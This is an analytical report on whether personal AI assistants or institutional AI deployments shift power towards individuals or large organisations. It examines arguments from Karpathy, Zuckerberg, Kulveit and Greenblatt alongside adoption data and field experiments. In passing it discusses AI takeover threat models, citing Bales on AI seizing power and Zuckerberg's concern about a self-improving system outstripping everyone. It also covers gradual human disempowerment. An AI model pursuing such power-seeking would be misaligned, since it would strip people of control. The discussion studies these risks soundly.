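# Personal AI assistants, institutional AI and the balance of power between individuals and large organisations

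## What is being compared, and what counts as a shift in power

Individuals and large organisations now both use artificial intelligence in their ordinary dealings with each other. A patient can use it to draft an appeal against a refused treatment, and the insurer can use it to help decide which treatments to refuse. There is an open dispute in AI governance about whether the technology will do more for individuals or for the companies and governments they deal with. Optimists expect cheap assistants to give ordinary people help that only the wealthy could buy before. Sceptics expect organisations to gain more, since they can spend far more on running the same systems and may come to need people less. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of people using the word "power" for different things.

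### Personal assistants and institutional deployments

A personal assistant is an AI system that a person uses for their own ends, whoever built it and runs it. Many of the newer ones are agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks an agent could do for its user, such as comparing prices, negotiating terms, challenging unfair charges and managing subscriptions. One of its examples is OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a browser where the user is already logged in, and so can access much of what the user can.

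An institutional deployment is an AI system that a company or government runs for its own purposes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, started one such programme on 1 January 2026. Doctors in six states must now either get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures or face a review before Medicare pays. Private companies do the reviewing, and CMS sought out firms that use tools such as AI and machine learning. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), these companies earn a percentage of the savings that their reviews produce. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company forfeits its payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal, according to Hanson's Newsweek report, *AI Companies Stand to Gain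 From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care* (2026). But patients do not choose the system or give it instructions.

Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026 for adults in the United States, is harder to classify. It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for the user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, but Muse carries no adverts, and Meta has promised to keep what people tell Muse out of its advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) notes that this promise is, for now, a policy Meta can revoke. Meta plans a confidential version that would prevent the company from seeing what happens in the user's workspace.

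Muse still counts as a personal assistant because the definition is based on use, not ownership. Someone who asks it to find a cheaper phone contract is pursuing their own ends and is its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. If Meta let phone companies pay for a place in the answer, the assistant would be serving two principals with conflicting interests. Whether a person has an assistant is therefore a separate question from whether that assistant is loyal to them.

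### Power to do things and power over others

Political theorists have long used "power" in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sets side by side. Power-to is a capacity to act. Thomas Hobbes described it in the seventeenth century as a person's present means to obtain some future good. Power-over is a hold on somebody else. In the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 formula, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Some theorists treat power-over as one kind of capacity among others, and some think the two are different concepts. This report doesn't need to settle that disagreement, because gains in power-to and gains in power-over work differently whichever side is right.

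Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to from power-over in the case of AI systems that seize power for themselves, but his reasoning applies equally to people and firms that use AI. Illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination, always has a loser, whereas a gain in power-to need not make anyone worse off. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and able to do more, and the patients can do more too. Gains in power-to can still hurt others indirectly, either because whoever gains it takes something scarce in the process or because of how they then use it. For example, an agent that watches all night for cancelled restaurant bookings gives its owner a new ability, but each table it books is unavailable to someone else.

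Power-over is not always bad. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Medicare's power to refuse a claim is also partly intended to benefit patients. CMS cites an estimate that treatment by providers later charged with fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. Someone could therefore agree that AI moves power towards an institution and still welcome the change.

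The balance of power between two sides is how far each can get its way when their interests conflict. Because it is relative, it can shift against people even as their lives improve. Suppose a bank customer without AI files one complaint a year, with a 50% chance of success. With an assistant she files ten, but the bank now uses its own AI to contest each one more effectively, and her chance of success falls to 30%. On average she now wins three complaints a year, up from one every two years. The bank gets its way in 70% of their disputes, up from 50%. In this example AI has helped the customer and also shifted power towards the bank.

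How much the relative measure matters depends on what the two sides are fighting over. The customer gained because more complaints were worth making. When only one job or flat is available, extra effort by everyone doesn't create another, so only relative strength matters.

### Power as dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson gave an account of where power over others comes from. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom. Power, he argued, belongs to a relation between two parties. His central claim is an equation:

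Pab = Dba

Emerson equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants the things A controls and falls with how easily B can switch to another source. A usually needs something from B as well, so B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B. A's advantage is the difference between the two. For example, a worker with no savings and no other offers depends heavily on her employer, who depends on her very little if he has a hundred applicants for her post. His advantage exists even in months when he asks for nothing unusual, because Emerson defines power as the resistance A could overcome, whether or not A tries.

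The equations allow four ways to make an unequal relation more balanced. B, the weaker party, can come to want less of what A offers, or find other sources for it. A can come to want more of what B offers, or lose its other sources, as happens when workers who used to compete for a job form a coalition. An AI assistant that finds and vets other lenders in a minute gives a borrower other sources of credit. AI can also make a relation more unequal. An employer who can get the same work from software has a substitute for the worker, which increases the employer's advantage even without a dispute between them.

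Emerson distinguished these changes from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party finds the stronger party's demands less painful to meet but remains just as dependent. Much of what people now praise in assistants looks like cost reduction. An agent that completes a benefit office's two-hour form in a minute saves the applicant nearly two hours, but she needs the benefit as much as before and cannot get it elsewhere. The office can also make the form longer.

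Emerson deliberately left personal skills and possessions out of his theory because he thought that what counts as an advantage varies endlessly from one relation to the next. This omission matters here because two patients who depend equally on the same insurer can fare very differently if one of them argues her appeal better. AI can therefore change who gets their way by changing how well each side handles a dispute or how much they depend on each other, and evidence about one of these effects is poor evidence about the other.

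### Training and inference

Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer pays for that computing before release. Inference means running the finished model, and somebody pays for it at every use. A user can often get better results from the same model by spending more on inference compute: letting it reason for longer, having it make many attempts and keeping the best, or setting several copies to work together. Regulators have mostly focused on training. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes, for instance, that the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold does not measure how much anyone spends on running a model afterwards.

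Training and inference costs fall on different parties. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a few technology firms can afford to train the largest models. Inference is much cheaper, but its cost rises as tasks become more complex, and providers usually charge more for stronger models for each token, the fragment of text by which they measure use. Performance therefore depends partly on how much the user pays. The paper also allows that the benefit of spending more may taper off, in which case a cheap tier would be enough for most purposes. How quickly the benefit tapers off matters a great deal to the dispute.

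### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes that arise along three dimensions: whether people have AI agents, how good those agents are, and how many they have.

Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. The product must be on sale, legal and technically accessible, and the person must be able to afford it and know how to use it. A working agent also needs software around the model and connections to other services, so access to a model alone is not enough.

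Quality covers the model's intelligence, its speed and reliability, its disposition (an aggressive agent may bargain well but serve customers badly) and its ability to use outside tools and data. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. Intelligence may become cheap while banks and platforms still limit tool use by deciding which agents can connect to their systems. Quality already differs among Muse users. Meta's more advanced model for the assistant, Muse Wonder, requires a subscription of $20 to $100 a month, according to MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026).

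Quantity is how many agents someone can run. Sharp and colleagues cite work in which performance on complex tasks rose as researchers added agents, with larger gains on harder tasks. They also cite work in which the returns shrank sharply when the agents were very similar, because they kept producing the same output. A company running ten thousand copies of one model therefore does not get ten thousand times the benefit.

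The case for treating unequal access to AI agents as a new kind of inequality, rather than as part of the old gap between people with and without computers, rests on delegation. A better tool makes its user more productive, but the user still has to be there, so the hours in the day limit what they can do with it. Agents work in parallel without the user. Running many of them is closer to directing a workforce, limited by what the user can pay for and supervise. When two people's agents bargain with each other, the outcome may also depend less on the people than on whose agents are better or more numerous, and the exchange can be over before either person has looked at it.

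The argument is mostly conceptual so far. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that automated negotiation and large-scale delegation remain largely unmeasured. Their dimensions also don't measure whether an agent works for its user or for the firm that supplies it, or how much an institution still needs the person it deals with, both of which affect power.

### Four worlds

A thought experiment helps to separate these causes by comparing four worlds that differ only in who has AI and how much they can spend on it. In the first, only individuals have AI, and in the second, only institutions do. In the third and fourth, both sides use the same models, but institutions have larger budgets in the third, while budgets are equal in the fourth.

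"Budget" has to mean what each side spends on one dispute. Suppose a company has a million customers and an AI budget a thousand times as large as any single customer's. If one customer in a hundred complains, ten thousand complaints share that budget, and the company can spend only a tenth as much on each complaint as the customer could spend on her own. A large organisation can choose to outspend individuals in the disputes it cares about, but it does not automatically outspend them in each one.

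| Worlds compared | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Only individuals have AI / only institutions have AI | Which side has more use for AI when the other cannot answer in kind |
| Only individuals have AI / same models, unequal budgets | How much of people's gain survives once institutions adopt AI and outspend them |
| Only institutions have AI / same models, unequal budgets | What access is worth to people who cannot match the spending |
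| Only individuals have AI / same models, equal budgets | How much of people's gain disappears when institutions respond, money aside |
| Only institutions have AI / same models, equal budgets | The most that access and a full subsidy together could do for people |
| Same models, unequal budgets / same models, equal budgets | What outspending buys, and nothing else |

Success stories may belong in the second row, where only individuals have AI. If people win more appeals by using AI against an agency that still answers by hand, that gain may not last once the agency adopts AI too.

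Even with equal models and equal budgets, the institution would still have advantages over the individual that predate AI. It drafts the contract, keeps the records, and can usually replace a customer more easily than the customer can replace it. Comparing that world with one without AI would show whether AI shrinks those advantages or adds to them.

All four worlds also assume that assistants serve their users faithfully and that institutions need people as much as they do now. The second assumption fails if an employer's AI does a worker's job. Even in the world of equal budgets, the worker's agent can then match the employer's agent argument for argument and still win her very little, because the employer no longer depends on anything she could withhold.

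## The argument that widely available assistants favour individuals

In *Power to the people* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that ordinary people were getting more out of AI than companies and governments. Governments or armies usually develop new technologies, corporations then adopt them, and the public gets them last, once they are cheap and easy to use, as happened with computers, flight and GPS. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, reversed this order. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when Karpathy wrote, and he thought LLMs had affected individuals far more than they had affected Google or the US government.

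### Karpathy's premises

He argues that LLMs have something close to expert knowledge in a very wide range of fields, but that the knowledge is shallow and they make mistakes. Organisations already employ lawyers, engineers and analysts, so an LLM mostly speeds up work they could do anyway. An individual is usually expert in one field at most. With an LLM, she can make sense of a contract, write a small program or analyse data for the first time, without paying anyone to help.

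For example, suppose a company's legal skill is 9 out of 10, a tenant's is 2 and a chatbot's is 6. The company gains little from the chatbot, but the tenant rises from 2 to 6, which shrinks the gap between them from seven points to three. A chatbot that scored 9 would close the gap. This part of the argument can therefore hold even if LLMs become more skilled, but only if the company can't get much more out of the same model than the tenant can.

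Karpathy also thought that organisations would be slow to use LLMs. A company has to connect a new tool to old systems, keep data secure, follow regulations and protect its brand, and a mistake that would only annoy a private user can get an employee fired. Office politics, bureaucracy and the need to retrain many people at once also slow large organisations down. Most of these obstacles should shrink as models become more reliable and companies gain experience, so they are more likely to delay organisations than to give individuals a lasting advantage.

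Karpathy's last premise concerns price. In 2025 the best models were cheap or free, and he wrote that "Money can't buy better ChatGPT." He was unsure that this would last. Whether it does depends on what he called the dynamic range of AI performance, meaning how much better the results get as someone spends more. Training larger models, letting them reason for longer and running several at once all widen the range. Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, narrows it. He accepted that once money can buy a dramatically better assistant, large organisations can buy more intelligence and rich families can get further ahead of everyone else.

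Companies now sell better assistants to people who pay more, as Meta does with Muse. That alone doesn't defeat Karpathy's argument, which depends on the difference not being dramatic. How much difference money makes varies from task to task.

Even if all these premises hold, they show only that individuals gain more power-to than organisations do. A tenant who can now write a good legal letter has gained a lot, but her landlord has lost very little if his lawyers, who now work slightly faster, can answer it.

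### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, also claims that widely available AI would let people hold institutions in check. He made this claim on 10 August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay about superintelligence, by which he means AI that exceeds human abilities. He treats individual empowerment as the source of prosperity, invention as the main purpose of superintelligence, and a balance of power as the foundation of safety.

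On prosperity, Zuckerberg argues that major advances have rarely come from established institutions alone. He gives the example of the Wright brothers, bicycle makers who believed people could fly, and expects small groups with superintelligent agents to run sizeable companies. On safety, he argues that no single AI could be good for everyone, because people's values conflict. He would rather have many agents, each aligned with its own user, that compete with and check each other as people do in markets and democracies. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026), that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss.

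Zuckerberg illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when they were in the wrong. Justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one, because today one side can often afford better representation than the other.

The example leaves out an intermediate case, where everyone has the same superintelligent lawyer but some people can pay for far more of its time. Zuckerberg relies on this kind of inequality elsewhere in the essay, where he expects the police and the armed forces to stay ahead of criminals partly because they will have more compute and so can get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". By the same reasoning, an insurer with more compute should have some advantage over a patient with the same model.

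Zuckerberg's plan for sharing out compute doesn't remove this problem. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people, and those who wanted more compute would pay for it through a continuous auction. He expects the auction to give everyone the lowest possible price and to direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people will pay, and Zuckerberg says compute will always be finite. If a tenant facing eviction can spare $50 for extra compute and her landlord is willing to spend $500 on the same case, the landlord gets it when capacity is short, even if the flat matters far more to her than to him.

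Zuckerberg also worries that a self-improving AI system might become so efficient that it commanded more intelligence than everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's compute. He proposes that Meta, other leading labs and cloud companies build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. Goodman (2026) objects in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that the few companies that control compute would still decide how to allocate it. Even if most of the capacity served people's own goals, some people could still get far more of it than others.

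Zuckerberg warns that an imbalance of power between individuals and the state could lead to a loss of freedom or even totalitarianism. He wants personal agents to have a private mode that even Meta cannot access. But he also proposes that labs give the US government technical staff and versions of new models saved partway through training, so that officials can find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the models. He would accept "potentially some period of advantage" for the government in using advanced systems.

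This early access is meant for defence, and it might spare the public longer delays. The state would still have stronger AI than its citizens for some time before each release, and Zuckerberg proposes no limit on what else agencies could do with it.

Zuckerberg and Karpathy also differ on whether individuals benefit by default. Karpathy described a pattern he thought was already under way, while Zuckerberg thinks the outcome depends on which companies lead. He writes that most other labs build AI mainly for companies and governments, and that if they win, the balance of power will favour large institutions. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since Meta sells personal agents. But if he is right, cheap models are not enough to favour individuals, because the outcome also depends on what companies build with them.

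### What companies earn from inconvenience

The case that assistants favour individuals is easiest to follow in shopping, because many companies profit from customers' lack of time and information. The economist Lionel Page collects examples in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (2026). Some sellers reveal extra fees only on the payment page, after the buyer has made the effort to choose. Phone companies and insurers sell contracts whose features are hard to compare. Hardly anyone reads the terms. In a study of 48,154 visitors to 90 software companies, at most 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least one second.

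Page cites the economist Peter Diamond's result that small inconveniences can have large effects on prices. In a simplified version, every shop in a town sells the same kettle for $20, and checking another shop takes time that a customer values at $1. One shop can raise its price to $20.50 without losing anyone already inside, because looking elsewhere would take $1 worth of time to save 50 cents. The other shops can do the same, and all of them can keep raising their prices until they reach what a monopolist would charge. If enough customers have assistants that compare every shop with almost no effort, the first shop to raise its price loses those customers, so the increases don't begin.

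A subscription trap makes it easy to sign up and hard to cancel. Page describes a Forbes writer who subscribed to the *New York Times* online in 2017 and then found he could cancel only by phone. He never got round to calling, and the payments stopped only when a thief took his credit card and he had to cancel it.

This invented example shows how much such a trap can be worth. A customer pays $15 a month for a service she no longer wants. Cancelling takes a 40-minute call, which she keeps putting off, so she has a 10% chance of cancelling before each monthly charge. If *p* is that chance, she makes (1 − *p*)/*p* unwanted payments on average. The table compares her with customers who use one of two kinds of assistant.

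| Situation | Chance of cancelling before each charge | Average unwanted payments | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10% | 9 | $135 |
| Assistant reminds her, but she has to make the call | 30% | 2.3 | $35 |
| Assistant cancels for her | 95% | 0.05 | $0.79 |

With 100,000 customers like her, the company collects $13.5 million from people who want to leave. If they all had assistants that could cancel for them, it would collect about $79,000. Sparing her the phone call is what Emerson called "cost reduction". But the assistant also shifts power to her, because the company can no longer keep charging her against her wishes.

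The company might try to limit its loss by insisting on speaking to the account holder in person. The assistant could then only send reminders, and the company would keep about a quarter of the money. It could also raise its monthly price. In markets where competition had led companies to use the income from forgetful customers to keep prices low, people who always cancelled on time would then pay more.

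Some information is also unavailable to any single customer. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which consumer groups asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79 depending on the shopper, a difference of up to 20%. Instacart said that its price tests were limited and random and used no personal data, and it ended them within two weeks of the report. The volunteers discovered the differences by comparing their prices. An assistant working for one shopper would have seen only one price unless it could find out what other people were paying.

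### Whether organisations are behind

Karpathy's claim that organisations lag behind individuals dates from 2025, and use of AI has grown quickly since. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Heavy use is less common but is growing faster. In polls by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, as Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

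Reported AI use is lower among businesses as a whole. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that said they had rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Having used a chatbot is not the same as having used AI at work in the past fortnight, but the typical business appears to be behind the typical person.

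Most businesses are small, however, and large ones use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026. AI was used by 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% of those with 100 to 249, and between 21% and 24% of those in every size class below 50. From December 2025 to May 2026, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Figures from before November 2025 are much lower, but they aren't comparable because the bureau then asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.

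The largest firms are the furthest ahead in using AI, whereas they should be the furthest behind if bureaucracy and old computer systems were the main obstacles. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by workforce. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, it put the share at 50% to 60%. The survey exaggerates large firms' lead, since a firm with 5,000 employees counts as a user even if only one team has tried AI. But people's banks, insurers and phone companies are usually large, so the figures for large firms are more relevant to the balance of power than the average.

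Other ways of counting give higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found that 55.9% of the US businesses in its records paid for AI in September 2026. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Neither sample is typical of all businesses, because Ramp's covers only firms in its own transaction data and 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Small businesses lag in Ramp's data too, although the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that industry matters much more than size.

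Evidence on how much organisations have changed gives Karpathy's claim more support. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

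This fits Karpathy's view that organisations with AI get little from it, at least up to early 2026. It is weaker evidence about the balance of power, because an insurer could become much better at contesting claims without a noticeable change in its overall productivity.

### Equal access and unequal benefit

Both essays treat access as the main thing individuals need. A field experiment in Kenya gives some reason to doubt this. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues tested whether an AI adviser would help people run small businesses. They recruited 640 owners, most of whom had never used generative AI. A random half got access to GPT-4 through WhatsApp between May and November 2023, and the other half got an online training guide. The researchers describe the experiment in more detail in *How AI Helps the Best and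 Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

On average the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been in the bottom half before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those in the top half may have done over 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. Weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which often raised costs and reduced margins without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. A cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

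GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one with access to an owner's accounts might give less generic advice. But a later trial suggests that the type of task also matters. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues tested 1,174 adults in Argentina in 2025. Participants answered an email from an imaginary boss, for which they had to work out from several documents what was going wrong in a business and propose a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated one. With an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller.

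The Argentine task was self-contained, and the assistant could supply most of a good answer. The Kenyan owners had to decide which problem to work on and which suggestions to trust, then live with the results. Some of the education gap also returned when participants answered follow-up questions from Cruces and colleagues without the assistant. Among those who had used AI for the main task, the less educated were 0.200 standard deviations behind the more educated. That matters to someone who prepares a complaint with an assistant and then has to defend it in person.

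Knowing where to use AI can be valuable too. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for it and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The gains were largest for the most successful firms, those at the 90th percentile and above.

Other evidence gives the optimists more support. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in online retail, with little sign that AI raised sales more for large or sophisticated sellers than for small ones. In China, new business registrations rose after ChatGPT's launch, and *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) attributes the whole increase to small firms and first-time entrepreneurs. Being able to start a business is the kind of new ability Karpathy had in mind. However, the effect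 was strongest in regions where more people had AI-related skills, and many new businesses fail.

None of these studies tested an individual against an institution, but they suggest where a personal assistant would help most. Appealing against a refused insurance claim resembles the task in Argentina, because the person already has the documents and the assistant's draft is close to what she needs to send. Deciding whether to accept a settlement is more like running a business in Kenya. An insurer makes that decision thousands of times and can learn from the results. A customer facing it for the first time may get equally good advice from her assistant, mixed with bad advice, and have little basis for telling them apart.

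## The argument that institutions gain more from the same technology

Karpathy and Zuckerberg say little about what happens when a bank and a customer in a dispute use the same AI. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects the bank to have the advantage. Even if everyone had an AI "representative", a personal assistant fully loyal to its user, he expects people would still lose influence to companies and states.

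*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without a sudden AI takeover, because their votes and consumer choices could gradually lose influence over the state and the economy as AI replaces human work and thought. Making each AI system loyal to its own user would not necessarily prevent this.

### Kulveit's premises

Kulveit doesn't number his premises, but the argument rests on five:

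1. Companies and states will have AI representatives, as individuals will.
2. How capable a representative is will depend on how much its principal spends on computing, even if every citizen gets some minimum.
3. Companies and individuals both think with human brains today, so one person can sometimes outwit a company. AI removes this limit on companies.
4. An organisation can move its thinking onto AI more easily than a person can.
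5. An organisation's agents can share goals and information, whereas the agents of different individuals have different goals and may struggle to work together.

Kulveit concludes that individuals' share of influence could fall even while their own tools improve. The fifth premise could support this conclusion without the second, because he applies it to a case where a company's agents are no more capable than anyone else's but the company has more of them. Subsidising an equally capable assistant for everyone would therefore not be enough to answer his argument.

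To illustrate the argument, Kulveit supposes that individuals have 60% of the agency in the world, companies 20% and states 20%. He made these numbers up, but they show how individuals' share of agency can shrink while their agency grows. If AI doubled what individuals can do and multiplied what companies and states can do by six, individuals would go from 60 units to 120, but companies and states would also have 120 each, so individuals' share would fall from 60% to a third. A worldwide share also hides how power differs between relationships. Emerson argued that power belongs to a particular relation, and a company could gain power over its suppliers while losing power to its customers.

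Kulveit expects personal assistants to help at the margin, and he would much rather people had them than leave only companies and states with representation. His paper with colleagues recommends developing AI delegates to advocate for people. But he thinks people will also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

### Greenblatt's case for AI representatives

A few days earlier, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) had argued in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* that loyal assistants would solve most of the problem. He calls the post a set of quick guesses. His claim holds only if the assistants are also competitive with the AI that others use and people get them before losing much of their power. He isn't sure the assistants will arrive in time.

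If they do, he expects people to keep the power they already have. A woman's assistant could invest her savings as well as anyone else's assistant could, so her share of the world's wealth would not shrink. It could also warn her when shareholders were losing control of a company, or voters were losing control of a government.

In the comments, Kulveit asked whether companies and states would have representatives too, and why the outcome would favour people if those representatives were much more powerful. He imagined having GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a stronger model, and expected the government to persuade his assistant of whatever the government wanted. Greenblatt wrote that he didn't plan to engage with comments because he wanted to limit his time on the topic, and he left the question open.

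His post partly answers this. People own companies and elect governments, and if their assistants tell them that managers or ministers are working against them, they can vote for replacements. This helps shareholders and voters, but it does much less for an insurer's patients, who have no vote on how the insurer uses its AI. Well-informed shareholders may even want the insurer to refuse more claims, since that can increase profits.

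Equally good advice for everyone may not preserve people's shares of wealth either. A reader who replied to Kulveit's post noted that large fortunes tend to earn higher returns, because some investments need a lot of capital. If a large fortune earned 7% a year and small savings earned 5%, the ratio between them would grow by 76% over 30 years.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that as long as results depend on the user's skill, a company's lawyers will get more out of AI than an ordinary person with little time to spare. Once AI is so good that skill no longer matters, the commenter added, it can also do that person's job, which leaves her with little bargaining power. The Argentine trial suggests that this argument is too simple, because a model that could not replace most workers still closed most of the education gap. The Kenyan experiment is more consistent with the argument,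 since stronger owners made better use of the same adviser.

The same commenter doubted that a government would keep paying for assistants that people could use to resist it. Another replied that powerful people compete with each other and need allies, so some of them would want to defend such a scheme.

### Access and spending

Kulveit's first premise is hard to dispute. Large US firms already use AI more than small ones, and Kulveit points out that anyone who denies the premise has to explain how individuals would get powerful AI while companies and governments went without. To bring this about, one reader of his post proposed that the government assign every citizen an equally powerful AI, and that these AIs debate under fixed rules in a kind of giant parliament. The reader accepted that this would work only if the government also banned powerful AI outside the parliament. Otherwise wealthy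 people could buy more and faster agents, and reckless people could gain an advantage by supervising theirs less.

The second premise depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Kulveit imagines an individual with a small, cheap model against a company that runs a later and stronger one at full power. The two sides differ in both model and budget, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of money. He says the result is unclear. His research group tried to study it by having AI systems of different strengths bargain with each other, but cut the work almost to nothing for lack of funding.

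### Whether human ability limited organisations

The third premise is partly a claim about how clever companies have been in the past. If they were never much cleverer than their cleverest employee, AI could free them from a limit that has protected everyone else, but it changes less if they were already far cleverer than any individual.

Chess offers an unusually clean test of combined judgement, because crowds have played single opponents. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov beat an online team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. The former champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 in 2024, according to Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 a crowd of more than 143,000 held Magnus Carlsen to a draw, as TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Most of the voters would have lost badly to Carlsen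 on their own, so combining their judgement helped them a great deal, but none of these crowds won. A company that had to win at chess would hire the strongest player it could find rather than hold a vote, and it would then play about as well as that player.

Adding people helps less and less on this kind of task. Suppose the quality of people's plans for winning a dispute averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and a company collects one plan from each person and uses the best. The best plan scores 123 on average with ten people, 138 with 100 and 149 with 1,000. These figures overstate the benefit, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers may not recognise the best plan. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo won a game after making a move that a commentator first took for a mistake and that a committee of human experts would probably have rejected.

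Some tasks divide up easily, and organisations have long been able to do more of them than any individual could. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. AISafety.info borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between systems that think faster, systems that combine many minds, and systems whose thinking is qualitatively better, and companies come closest to the second.

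A lawsuit involves both kinds of task. A company can split the reading of 100,000 documents among 50 lawyers, but it can't split up the choice of argument in the same way. Until now, an individual with a brilliant lawyer could compete on the argument and still lose because nobody on her side had time to read the documents. With AI, the company can have better arguments than its best lawyer's, as Kulveit says, but the individual can also have all the documents read. His premise leaves out this gain to the individual, which should help her most in disputes she was losing because her side lacked time.

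How far AI frees the company also depends on how much the company delegates to it. If managers approve only strategies they understand, their judgement still limits what the company can do, just as a customer's judgement limits her if she follows only advice she can check.

### Moving an organisation onto AI

Kulveit would bet that it is "easier to upload Google, than to upload you", because a person's brain is already well suited to running that person, while a company has to run on thousands of brains that were not made for the purpose. The company loses information and time whenever those people have to communicate, so it has more to gain from being uploaded.

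*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) describes how much firms could gain if AI could do any job. A firm could make as many copies of its best engineer, with all their experience, as its computing budget allowed. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, and a central AI could learn from everything the copies saw. Patel gives this account only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and today's firms are a long way from it.

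He also sees limits. A firm learns from markets whether its plans work, and one that grows very large could gradually lose that check. The existing information gap between managers and shareholders would also widen, because AI managers would know everything about the business while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

A personal agent needs information about what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people generally can't specify their preferences completely. They describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for matches on people's behalf. The clones can search through an unlimited number of candidates, but each is a slightly inaccurate copy of its owner. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person.

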